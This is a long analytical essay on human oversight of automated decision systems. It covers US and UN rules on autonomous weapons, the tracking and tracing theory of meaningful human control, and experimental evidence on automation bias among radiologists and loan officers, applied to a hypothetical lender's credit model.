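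### The American standard

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful human control. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop for either.

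The 2023 version may soon be replaced. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, which relays *Washington Post* reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The definitions are also in dispute. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the department to update them but keep their basic structure.

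Unless a weapon falls into an exempt category, senior officials review it twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. They consider, among other things, whether the design will let commanders and operators exercise judgement and whether there is an adequate plan for testing. The second review takes place before the weapon goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

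By then, the developers must have shown in realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stop or request an operator's input. Its users need training and clear procedures, and lawyers must have reviewed the weapon. If its operating state later changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review but not these other requirements.

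One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises. A ship's automatic gun may have only a few seconds to hit an incoming missile, which is too little time for anyone to usefully approve each shot. But the captain decides whether to switch the gun to automatic, knowing which waters the ship is in and whether airliners are nearby.

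That example makes the argument in a 2018 US working paper for the UN talks look sensible. The United States argued that the important thing is for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Someone who approves strikes by reflex may have full control over a weapon, because no strike happens without them, and still exercise little judgement. People can exercise more judgement earlier, when they decide what a weapon should recognise, test whether it does so, and authorise its use in a particular place. On this view, some automation gives people more influence over the result, because a guided weapon is more likely to hit the commander's intended target.

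This is about the best official support for training oversight anywhere. The two reviews resemble the lender's release committee, and the rule on retesting resembles what a careful lender would do after each monthly retraining. But the directive's central sentence is about commanders and operators, the people who use the weapon. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, it makes developers responsible for enabling someone else's judgement. The captain's decision is also much narrower than the committee's. The captain might switch the gun to automatic for twenty minutes against one kind of threat, while a committee that approves a model for a year authorises 3.65 million decisions about people whose circumstances it doesn't know.

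### Control over each attack, or over its setting

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war require people to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which is difficult when the target is unknown.

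Some states and campaigners conclude that a person should control each attack, but an attack can be larger than a single shot. A commander who sends ten drones against a column of tanks she has just seen on video has arguably controlled one attack, even if software decides which drone hits which tank. If she presses the same button to send them to search 400 square kilometres for two days, she has controlled very little.

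The ICRC would limit the setting in which a weapon operates, but it also supports testing. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls requirements for testing and for predictable, reliable targeting essential to meaningful human control. The two sides are closer on this point than they sound. But the ICRC would also ban some uses however well the weapon performed in tests. It would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people, because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would let them target objects only if those are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships.

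The ICRC would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that has temporarily carried troops. The bus is a lawful target while the army uses it and becomes a protected civilian object again when that use ends. A tank is almost certain to be a military target both when someone sets the weapon's target profile and when the missile arrives. Control in advance works much better for facts that stay the same between those two times.

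Lenders face the same problem, with far lower stakes. A specification can set in advance how to treat an applicant with three unpaid loans. The nurse's fall in income is more like the bus, because its meaning depends on why it happened and whether it is over. The ICRC's approach would suggest automating the stable cases and sending the others to a person, which would leave far fewer than 10,000 files a day for human review.

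### What the states agreed, and what they deleted

The negotiators eventually combined the rival words in the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had debated what that phrase meant three months earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

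The draft was fairly specific about how states should achieve it. They should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
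- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

Another part covered the weapon's whole life. Before use, states should conduct legal reviews, test the weapon in realistic simulations, and make sure commanders and operators understand what it can and cannot do. They should review significant modifications and reduce bias in the data and in people's reliance on the system.

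Much of this is training oversight, or close to it. The third measure, for example, would freeze a learned system during a mission, and the Austrian law on automated official decisions has a similar requirement. But the draft placed this work alongside command during use and did not let states choose between them. It also defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if an operator set the target parameters. Writing the criteria in advance therefore doesn't count as taking part in the selection, which is also the case under Article 22 of the GDPR.

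The next draft, from July 2026, was stronger in some respects. According to the ICRC, it required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. American and Russian diplomats then had much of the protective language removed on the last day of the talks. The *Washington Post*, citing documents it had seen and three people with knowledge of the talks, reported that the deletions included the requirement of predictable and reliable operation and a reference to ethical considerations. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that the diplomats also removed a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before a strike. The revisions took place over the final 15 hours of negotiations, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026).

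The deletion of both kinds of safeguard matters because a state that believed in exercising judgement through design and testing would have had good reason to keep "predictable and reliable", even while it resisted human review of each target. The deletions may reflect general resistance to international rules more than any theory of control. They still make the American argument less reassuring, since testing provides little control if the weapons don't have to meet a standard.

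The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told the preparatory meeting that the report still required human judgement and control and specified how people should exercise them. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch thought the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a good enough basis for a treaty.

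In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, more than 70 supported using the group's work this way, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

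The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. It decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave up one phrase after another. A "protocol" became an "instrument", and the text left its legal force open. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions, and by half past three states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents of a stronger text.

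No treaty yet defines human control over autonomous weapons, and there is no agreed deadline for one. Some supporters of a treaty still use the older phrase. During the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". A company that cites the phrase as an established international standard would overstate the level of agreement.

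### One strike every 86 seconds

Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages at least one target every 86 seconds. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

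The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. A single officer approving all of them would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have studied many of the targets weeks before the war. Assessing the human decisions would require records of who approved each strike, when, and what information they had.

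In 86 seconds, an officer can check that the coordinates match the file and that nobody has marked the site as protected, but she can't find out whether a building has changed use since the last photograph. More time would probably help only if she could use it to get new information.

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, outsiders cannot say with confidence whether the people who approved the strike had a realistic chance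 of stopping it.

The explanations in the press point to different remedies. If the intelligence was old, the military needed better control over its data before the campaign, similar to the work of the lender's training team. If people ignored warnings, someone with authority needed to listen to them in time. A rule that a human must have the final say would not have fixed either problem by itself. Most rules on autonomous weapons would not have applied either, because the usual definitions exclude a system that recommends targets for people to approve.

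Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces choose targets, criticises the debate for concentrating on the final moment of the targeting process. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof describes control as spread across the whole process. A commander sets the objectives, analysts identify and study possible targets, lawyers and planners estimate the harm to civilians, and others choose the weapon and assign the mission. A pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without ever seeing what it hits. The pilot relies on everyone who worked on the target before takeoff, so looking only at the pilot would miss most of the control that people exercised.

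The lender could make the same argument, since its staff also do their most important work before the final moment. But in Ekelhof's process, several people consider the particular target, whereas the lender's staff consider how to treat applicants in general and nobody considers the nurse. Ekelhof's account directly supports dividing the work on one case among many people, but not making rules for many cases. When work is divided, each person can also assume that somebody else has checked, and the lender should watch for this.

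### Tracking and tracing

If the final approval can be empty and the earlier work can matter more, one needs some way to tell when people are in control at all. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for an autonomous system, and both are necessary:

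1. **Tracking.** The system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software stand between the people and the result. It must also respond to the facts that make those reasons apply.
2. **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who helped to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

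A thermostat illustrates the basic idea of tracking. When people in a room want more heat and turn the dial, the heating comes on without anyone having to light the boiler. If the dial is disconnected and the heating happens to come on when they want it, they are comfortable but not in control. The tracking condition itself is more demanding than this example because it concerns moral reasons.

Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A man who is too drunk to steer has little control when he hits a cyclist, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Similarly, the person responsible for an autonomous system need not be present when it acts.

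Neither condition requires a person to review each decision, and such review does not by itself satisfy them. If the press accounts of Minab are right, the file was out of date, so the process would have approved the strike whether or not children were using the building at the time. In that case, the process failed to respond to the most important reason against the strike, even though a human had the final say.

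Tracking leaves open whose reasons should count when people want different things. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio address this question for cars that can drive either manually or automatically. They distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to the action, from distal reasons, which are more general and further removed in time. A driver's intention to overtake now is a proximal reason, while wanting to get home safely and society's interest in drivers keeping to the speed limit are more distal. A car that won't exceed the limit responds less to an impatient driver and more to the people who made the traffic rules. So an automated system can reduce one person's control and still be under meaningful human control, if it responds to the reasons that ought to prevail.

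Specifications consist mostly of distal reasons. The lender's team decided in March that a temporary fall in income should count for little, and a model that has learned this may respond to the team's reason for years. If an officer talks to the nurse in October and concludes that this refusal is a mistake, the officer has a proximal reason. The trained model cannot respond to that reason, so somebody has to be able to act on it outside the model.

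Some legal duties require that a proximal reason be able to prevail over a distal one, including those behind the overseer's power to override under Article 14 of the AI Act and the right to human intervention under Article 22(3) of the GDPR. Control through training can do much more to satisfy the duties on data and discrimination, which mostly concern distal reasons.

### Applying the conditions to the lender's model

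To show that its model tracks the reasons behind the specification, the lender needs more than a good average error rate. Its testers could take 1,000 old applications and copy each one with a single change, a six-month fall in income during parental leave followed by a full recovery. Under the specification, such a fall is nearly irrelevant, so nearly all the answers should stay the same. In a second set of 1,000 copies, the income falls and doesn't recover, so many answers should change. Both sets are necessary, because a model that ignored income would do perfectly on the first.

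The testers also need to rule out lucky results. Suppose the model approves the nurse because it has learned that hospital employees tend to repay. It has responded to her employer rather than to the temporary nature of her leave, so it may still refuse a self-employed plumber who took the same six months off. Repeating the test with different employers would expose this, as would a case the specification never mentions, such as a shop worker who lost three months' pay after a flood. The reason for discounting parental leave applies equally to the shop worker, so if the model treats her much worse, it has probably learned an exception for leave without the reason behind it.

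These tests change the facts, but to test whether the model follows people's reasons, the lender also has to change a policy and check how the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the team decides to refer applications showing an absence of more than nine months to an officer, and retrains the model accordingly. If the new version refers those applications and treats the others as before, the team's decision has governed the behaviour. If refusals also rise among part-time workers, retraining has changed something the team didn't decide to change. With monthly retraining, even a successful change can take up to a month to reach applicants, whereas a hard-coded rule could take effect the same afternoon. Tracking fails for people who apply before the retrained model is in use. How closely models follow their specifications is an empirical question, and results of this kind are the relevant evidence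 on tracking.

The lender's tests would still prove only that the model does what its authors specified. Australia's Robodebt program followed its specification exactly, and the specification was unlawful. The condition refers to the *relevant* moral reasons, so a model that faithfully applies a bad specification does not meet it. The tests can't settle whether the lender's reasons are good, so the lender also needs lawyers, auditors and complaints from applicants. It has to be willing to change the specification when they reveal a problem.

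Tracing requires the lender to find at least one suitable person, which can be surprisingly difficult in a large company. The engineer who trained the model knows that it performs worse on irregular incomes, but may think of lending policy as someone else's business. The head of lending knows that she answers for refusals, but may never have seen the test results. Neither has both parts of the understanding that tracing requires, so on a strict reading the condition isn't met. A lender can fix this fairly easily by requiring the head of lending to study the results, including the worst ones, before she signs the release.

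Her signature is weak evidence of what she understood. Stronger evidence would be her explanation of which applicants the model serves worst, how a wrongful refusal harms them, and why she released it anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for an understanding of capabilities and possible effects, which she can have without being able to predict the nurse's result, even if nobody can read the model's inner workings. But if tests haven't covered a whole class of applicants, it's doubtful that anyone at the lender can understand the effects on them.

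A lender that bought its model has more trouble, because its staff know the borrowers but may have received only a brochure about the model, while the vendor's engineers, who understand the model, may know nothing about these borrowers. Before buying, the lender should get the vendor's test results for applicants like its own, or run the tests itself.

### Why passing both conditions doesn't settle the legal duty

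Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their conditions to prevent gaps in moral responsibility. If a machine does something terrible and nobody controlled it, there may be nobody it's fair to blame. A statute can have other purposes, such as letting the applicant be heard, and legislators can require a person where moral theory wouldn't, as California did with denials of medical care.

So the lender could satisfy both conditions and still break the law. Its model might respond to the right reasons, and its head of lending might understand the model thoroughly and accept the blame for its mistakes, but the lender still breaches Article 22(3) if nobody will reconsider the nurse's refusal when she asks. Conversely, if a conscientious officer reviews every file, the decisions might no longer be "solely automated", even if nobody at the lender understands the model well enough to satisfy tracing.

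A court applying the British test of "meaningful human involvement" would start with the statute's words and purpose. The shared word "meaningful" is not a reason to read the philosophers' definition of meaningful control into that test. The test concerns human involvement in taking the decision, while tracing, under the philosophers' definition, can lead to someone who left the project a year before.

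The theory is more useful where the law doesn't specify a method. Article 14 of the AI Act requires proportionate measures, and a lender has to justify the ones it picks. Tests that change one reason at a time would help the lender show which applications the model handles as intended and which need an officer. The tracing condition would help it choose a person who understands the system well enough to oversee it. That person would also need the legal power to stop the system and a way to learn about cases like the nurse's, because being the right person to blame doesn't give her either.

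## Measuring whether review of each decision works

An overseer who can change a result and learns about the nurse's case in time still has to notice if the result is wrong and leave it alone if it is correct. Researchers have measured both abilities, mostly in doctors reading scans. Reviewers miss many errors, though one of the most alarming figures comes from an experiment in which people and AI did very well together.

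### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose the lender's model gets 200 of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong, and officers review all 10,000. They catch 40 per cent of the wrong decisions, which removes 80 errors. They also overturn 1 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98. The lender ends the day with 218 errors instead of 200, and it has paid for the review. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real lender.)

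In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

error rate × catch rate > share of correct outputs × false override rate

Here the left side is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0080 and the right side is 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, so review makes things slightly worse. There are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the officers introduce more errors than they fix even though they overturn only one correct decision in a hundred. To break even, they would have to catch 49 per cent of the errors, or overturn no more than about one correct decision in 120.

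The forced-error tests that AESIA suggests measure only the catch rate. If an officer corrects 8 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 20 per cent, review corrects more errors than it introduces only if the officer overturns fewer than one in 245 correct decisions. To measure how often that happens, the lender needs to plant correct results as well as wrong ones.

The condition gets harder to meet as the model improves. With the same officers and three different models, the daily figures would be:

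| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

So if the training team does its job well, it weakens the case for having officers check every application, but checking selected ones can still reduce errors. Suppose the lender can pick out 500 applications, a twentieth of the total, that contain half of the 200 errors, perhaps by choosing those that are close to the cut-off or where the applicant has objected. The same officers would catch 40 errors and introduce 4, leaving 164 in total, which is fewer than if they checked every application.

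This works only if the lender knows where its model is unreliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses the harder case in which nobody knows this beforehand. It proposes an algorithm that learns where human checks are most needed and directs a fixed amount of review there. A lender that used a similar method would learn only from the errors its officers recognised.

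The condition also gives every error equal weight. Correcting a wrongful refusal gets an applicant a loan she should have had, while overturning a correct refusal may lose the lender money and leave the borrower with a debt she can't repay. If the lender gave each error corrected twice the weight of each error introduced, the 80 corrections would outweigh the 98 new errors. A court applying a law on fundamental rights might well choose different weights from the lender's.

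### Why people miss errors they could have caught

The table assumes that officers catch 40 per cent of errors however good the model is, which is probably too optimistic. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experimental evidence, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), distinguishes two related problems. Complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and monitor the automated task less because manual tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias leads people to fail to act because the system didn't alert them (an omission error) or to follow its advice when it is wrong (a commission error).

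Parasuraman and Manzey explain both mainly through attention. An officer with forty files in her queue gains nothing from checking the bank statements behind a refusal if she finds that the model was right. After a few hundred such checks, she trusts the model and starts to skip some. Usually nothing bad happens, so she skips more. She may also open the nurse's statements, look at the six months of lower income, and not take in what it means, because she already expects the refusal to be correct.

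A more reliable model gives her more reason to behave this way. Bauer (2026) writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of AI liability, that the capacity to oversee "decays precisely when the system is good".

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in novices and experienced people, and automation bias in teams and individuals. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. The review predates today's AI by more than a decade, but its conclusions are a problem for any law that relies on overseers being aware of the bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act partly does.

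### Experiments with doctors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

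We can apply the condition above to these percentages. At those rates, the very experienced radiologists would correct about 5.5 of the 12 wrong suggestions and wrongly change about 5 of the 28 right ones, so their review would barely help. The inexperienced radiologists would correct about 2.4 and wrongly change about 5.7, so the grades would be more accurate without their review. This calculation slightly understates the radiologists' performance, because choosing between neighbouring grades is partly a matter of judgement.

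The results also don't transfer directly to hospitals or banks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that Dratsch and colleagues simulated the AI, so they measured how radiologists respond to supposed machine advice rather than how they use a real product. The simulated AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which makes it much less accurate than the lender's system.

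Experience may protect reviewers from automation bias more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a small experiment in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 either way.

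But very experienced readers can still miss what the AI misses. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial product on ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers reviewed 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, again with the AI, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI had failed to mark 14 cancers. On these, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it, and their eyes settled on the images slightly less often. The AI had also marked something suspicious in 14 harmless cases. The readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the AI, up from 21 per cent without it.

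AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full study published in July, reports that the researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more prompts, because prompts slowed reading. In this pilot study, the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the drop in detection is weak evidence of how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

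The result still matters for a lender that relies on alerts. If the model flags doubtful refusals for an officer, she may be quite good at dismissing pointless flags, but she is less likely to find the nurse's refusal among those the model didn't flag. The training team decides what the model flags, so it partly decides which errors an officer has a realistic chance of catching.

The tendency to look where the AI points can also help. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI support, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time examining areas with real lesions, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change.

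### The 45.5 per cent

Bauer cites a figure from another medical experiment as evidence that Article 14's provision on automation bias can fail. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that 40 clinicians made with AI assistance. The clinicians had looked for ruptured knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, once with the AI and once without it, two weeks apart. Some used the AI in the first session and others in the second.

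The percentage is correct, but Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, leaves out that the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent with the AI. Forty clinicians reading 200 scans produce 8,000 diagnoses, of which they got about 1,020 wrong without the AI and 290 wrong with it. Correct AI diagnoses fixed 833 of the errors clinicians had made alone, while wrong ones misled clinicians into 132 new errors, which are 45.5 per cent of the 290. The share is that high largely because the AI had removed most of the other errors.

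The clinicians also improved on the AI. The breakdown that Wang and colleagues give implies that the system was wrong on about 9 per cent of the scans, which would be some 720 errors if the clinicians had accepted every answer. They reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those cases and departed from a correct AI diagnosis less than 1 per cent of the time. They therefore corrected the AI on about 6 per cent of all scans (0.09 × 0.67) and introduced an error on about 0.6 per cent (0.91 × 0.007), so review met the condition by a factor of about ten.

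The high error rate made this easier, since each clinician had about 18 errors to catch instead of the four that a system as accurate as the lender's would have produced. The clinicians also had good independent evidence in the scan itself and the patient's history, which they knew how to read. An officer who sees only the model's score and the nurse's application form may be unable to tell a wrongful refusal from a rightful one, however hard she tries.

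Wang and colleagues told the clinicians that low-confidence AI diagnoses were unreliable, and the screen displayed the confidence level, but those diagnoses still misled people. In interviews, clinicians later denied that the AI had misled them. The lender therefore shouldn't rely on its officers' own accounts of how independent they are. Reading times are also weak evidence, because the clinicians were both faster and more accurate with the AI, taking 9.4 seconds per scan compared with 14.0 without it.

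One remedy is to hide the AI's answer where it is likely to do more harm than good. Wang and colleagues estimated in a simulation that withholding it on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented 41.7 per cent of the cases in which it misled someone, while losing 3.2 per cent of the helpful corrections. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6 per cent. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a related method for healthcare, where predictions may be less accurate for certain groups of patients. The lender's training team could build such a filter for applicants with irregular incomes. An officer would then decide those applications without first seeing the model's recommendation.

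### Overseers who knew that the model discriminated

Most of the medical experiments test whether people notice a mistake. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people making lending and hiring decisions resist a bias they have been told about. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs.

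The applicants were real people who had taken part earlier. In the lending version, each had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to send back to the lender. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned, so they had a reason to choose well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI, which had both inputs removed. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

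The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. They had favoured women without AI, but the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because the professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

The participants often overrode the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the participants didn't override the AI in the right cases. Overturning many refusals therefore doesn't by itself show that the lender's officers are protecting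 anyone.

Changing the model did more to reduce gender bias than warning the people who used it. This is good evidence for training oversight, from a task fairly close to the lender's. But the nationality result shows that a fair model can't guarantee a fair decision if someone else makes the final choice. The change also reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent. Only a few euros per person were at stake, and real loan officers might take more care when an applicant's home depends on the decision, or less when they have a daily target.

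HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a University of Washington experiment, in which people's hiring choices reflected the bias of the AI advising them. The bias dropped by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to detect subconscious bias. That reduction is useful if it lasts, but most of the bias remained.

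### When people and AI do better together

A single experiment can mislead, because results depend heavily on the task and on how good the AI is. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured as Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

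People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

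A better model will usually still improve the final decisions, although reviewers may undo part of the improvement. The loss in these findings is relative to what the AI could have done alone, and people gained more from AI help when the AI alone outperformed them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

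Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the comparison in October, using a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new studies of generative AI. The update covers 420 papers, hardly any of them in the earlier set. As before, people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever does better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from far fewer results, because few researchers also tested the AI alone. The lender's model is a conventional statistical one, so the 2024 analysis may be the closer match.

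The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people working alone in the 2026 one. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports an experiment in which a biased AI made doctors' diagnoses worse even when its predictions were explained. The lender would be unwise to assume that listing reasons beside each refusal will make its officers good reviewers.

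Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. Combinations that did this performed better in the 2026 analysis, but the comparison is exploratory and does not prove that the division caused the improvement. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the whole decision after seeing the AI's input, as loan reviewers usually do.

The lender's officers are probably like the hotel-review readers when they predict default from an ordinary bank statement. They may be more like the birdwatchers when they read the nurse's letter about her leave and judge whether her old income will return. The lender could sensibly leave routine predictions to the model and have officers settle facts that the model can't assess. If an officer confirms that the nurse's leave is over, the system could use that fact to recalculate the risk, so that the officer doesn't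 have to guess it.

Combining separate judgements can help too. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes that cancelled out. An officer who reads the model's answer first is likely to lose some of that advantage, because her mistakes will become more like the model's.

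### Whether a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argues that the usual legal response to this evidence, requiring human oversight, makes matters worse. Such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. Green argues that people mostly can't, so the requirement offers little protection, yet it makes agencies more comfortable adopting doubtful systems because a human will supposedly catch the errors. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green writes that these policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and to avoid accountability for the harm.

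This could happen at the lender. Suppose the training team reports that the model wrongly refuses people returning from leave twice as often as similar applicants. Someone on the release committee replies that an officer can always override the model, and the committee approves the launch. If officers reverse 40 per cent of the wrongful refusals, the other 60 per cent stand. Without the officers, the committee might have sent the model back for retraining.

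Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a given kind of decision and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and have to approve it before the agency could use the system.

Much of this work would happen before release, so training oversight would have a larger role. But Green would also have the agency test the reviewers, while most companies test only the model. For the lender, this would mean testing the officers and the model together on old files with known outcomes, and comparing their results with those of the model alone and the officers alone.

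Robodebt shows a weakness in the proposal. Australian officials used their method despite legal advice against it, and people who ignore their lawyers can also approve their own unconvincing justifications. Public review is supposed to prevent this, but private lenders have no equivalent public process, so an outside auditor or regulator would have to review their justifications.

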